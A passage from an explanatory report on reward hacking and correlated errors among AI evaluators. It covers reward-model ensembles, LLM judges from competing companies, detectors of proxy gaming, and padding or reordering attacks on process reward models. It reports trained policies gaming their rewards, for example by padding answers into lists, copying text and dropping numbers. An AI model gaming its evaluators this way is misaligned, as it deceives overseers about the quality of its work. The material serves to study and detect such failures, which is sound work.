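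The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more reward hacking in policies trained by reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores had. The larger reward model had evidently overrated some of the same outputs as the reward models used to train those policies.

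The researchers then looked at what the trained policies had learned and found five habits that ensembling did not prevent:

- A dialogue assistant turned its answers into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly 50% after training on the ensemble's mean. Training on a single member had the same effect for three of the five.
- Summaries of Reddit posts grew to about twice their original length.
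- Those summaries also copied more, and their longest match with the original post doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter when the reward was for factual accuracy.
- The same news summaries left out more of the numbers.

Rewarding short summaries without numbers is understandable, because they contain few claims that could be false. But every member of the ensemble learned to reward such features from similar data, and the policy then took them much further than any example in that data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the cases they were trained to distinguish, but badly far from them, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

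These results came from training on the mean score. Training on the minimum might have slowed the drift towards lists, since training on two of the five members produced less of it. It could not have done much to stop the news summaries from becoming shorter and losing numbers, because that happened whichever member supplied the reward.

### Do different companies' models make different errors?

Those ensembles combined small models with the same architecture. A developer today can combine large models from competing companies, whose evaluations might seem much more independent.

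*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

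The pattern held on other tasks. On two more sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where the models choose the better of two responses, the nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best single model beat the majority each time. (Picking out that model requires the correct answers, so a developer could not simply have used it instead.)

In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. A person who reviewed only the 681 pairs on which the judges disagreed could have corrected about 250 of the majority's 280 errors. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of error on ordinary inputs, but this review would have missed the 29 unanimous errors, which are the ones that training on the judges' scores would reward.

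Some obvious ways to make the judges more independent did not work:

- Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels changed the effective number by no more than 0.03.
- Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.
- Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93.

The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60.

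The task may explain part of this correlation, because people often disagree about such sentences. If all the models favour a reasonable minority reading, the test counts it as a shared error. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than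 others, so even unrelated models would match more often than random choice predicts. But two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for the company that developed them and, where known, their size and architecture. A second strong evaluator may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes. This is not a reason to use weaker evaluators, because they make more mistakes.

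A language model judge that uses its own answers as the answer key marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In the same study, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. An ensemble can have this problem too if its members share the policy's misconceptions.

### What adds information

A critic is a useful addition to an ensemble if it rejects bad outputs that the existing members accept, and its overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to this. Suppose an ensemble wrongly accepts 40 outputs in a labelled test set. A critic that is right 90% of the time overall but rejects only 4 of the 40 adds less protection than one that is right 80% of the time and rejects 20. Measuring this requires labels, but not a huge number, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items.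 The test set should include outputs from a policy trained on the ensemble's score, since those are the most likely to contain shared errors.

Changing how a critic checks work may help more than using a critic from a different developer. Barkallah and colleagues found that a model caught more errors when it checked a proof in separate modules than when it read the proof directly, while repeated runs of either method added little. A critic that does each calculation with a calculator goes further, because padding and confident wording cannot change the result of 5 − 1.

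An exact check, such as comparing final answers with a key, provides the outside evidence that the identification result requires. It shows whether outputs that every evaluator approved are wrong. The developer should also check a random sample of outputs with high, unanimous scores, because checking only disagreements can never find an error that all the evaluators share.

Finding no failures in a small sample still leaves some doubt. Chen found no joint failures among 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the 95% interval for the joint failure rate still reached about 3%. Stronger guarantees can need far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on overstatement with 80 pairs of GSM8K solutions, using exact answers as one of the two comparison sources. The limit was as wide as the range of possible values, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.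 Exact checks also miss problems they do not measure, such as bad reasoning that leads to the right answer.

Rescoring an output after a harmless change works differently. It does not require the true quality, only the knowledge that the change left it alone. If x is the output and x′ the edited version, then

s(x′) − s(x) = [q + e(x′)] − [q + e(x)] = e(x′) − e(x)

Suppose two evaluators give a padded solution 0.92 and 0.90, and the developer then removes the padding without changing the solution's quality. If the scores drop to 0.80 and 0.79, the drop reflects a change in the evaluators' errors, which means both were rewarding the padding. Comparing the two evaluators would not have revealed this, because their scores were close both before and after the edit.

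This method also misses some errors, because an error that is the same before and after the edit cancels along with the quality. If both evaluators accept a false theorem, they will probably accept a reworded version too. The edit must also actually be harmless, and some of the reorderings in *EST-PRM* were not.

According to Afrin and Shihab, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) builds a detector on this principle. The detector makes controlled changes to separate gains due to better content from those due to features a policy can exploit.

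*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of that work, reports detection rates for a different method. The researchers ran six automatic detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. The researchers also used these labels to choose the thresholds, by cross-validation.

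Those rates are much higher than the ones for ensemble flagging in *EST-PRM*, but the task was easier because two of the six detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective. One of them raises a flag when the correlation between the reward and that measure falls by more than 0.5. Both detectors have outside evidence that an ensemble of learned evaluators lacks. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well rescoring would detect a padded proof.

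### When the critic is unaffected but detection is still poor

Shared error is only one possible reason for a low detection rate. Ensemble flagging in *EST-PRM* missed most of the attacks, but not necessarily because they fooled both the PRM and the critic. Padding and reordering considerably lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness but hardly changed the critic's.

At least two other explanations fit. The critic was weak from the start, and the published rule uses its verdict only to cancel flags. Each explanation calls for a different remedy:

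| Cause | Effect of the attack on the critic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Its score rises along with the PRM's | An exact check, or a critic with different errors |
| Weak critic | Little, but its verdicts were often wrong already | A more accurate critic |
| Unsuitable rule | Little, but the rule makes poor use of its verdicts | A different rule |

A small average change does not completely rule out shared error. The critic might have begun to accept the solutions that the PRM overrated, while its other verdicts changed in the opposite direction. To check, a developer could take the wrong solutions whose PRM scores rose after the attack and count how many the critic rejected before the attack but accepted afterwards.

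Even a perfect critic of correctness could not detect structural attacks, because they leave correctness unchanged. It would give the same verdict to a solution before and after the attack. If half of the solutions are wrong, it would reject half of the altered ones and half of the unaltered ones, so as a detector of alterations it would have a TPR of 50%, an FPR of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5.

Such a critic can help only if its score is compared with the PRM's. If it gave graded scores that were normally within 0.05 of the PRM's, padding that raised the PRM's score by 0.12 and left the critic's unchanged would stand out, even without the original solution for comparison. A critic that gives only 0 or 1 is too coarse for this, because an unpadded solution that scores 0.80 from the PRM and 1 from the critic already shows a difference of 0.20.
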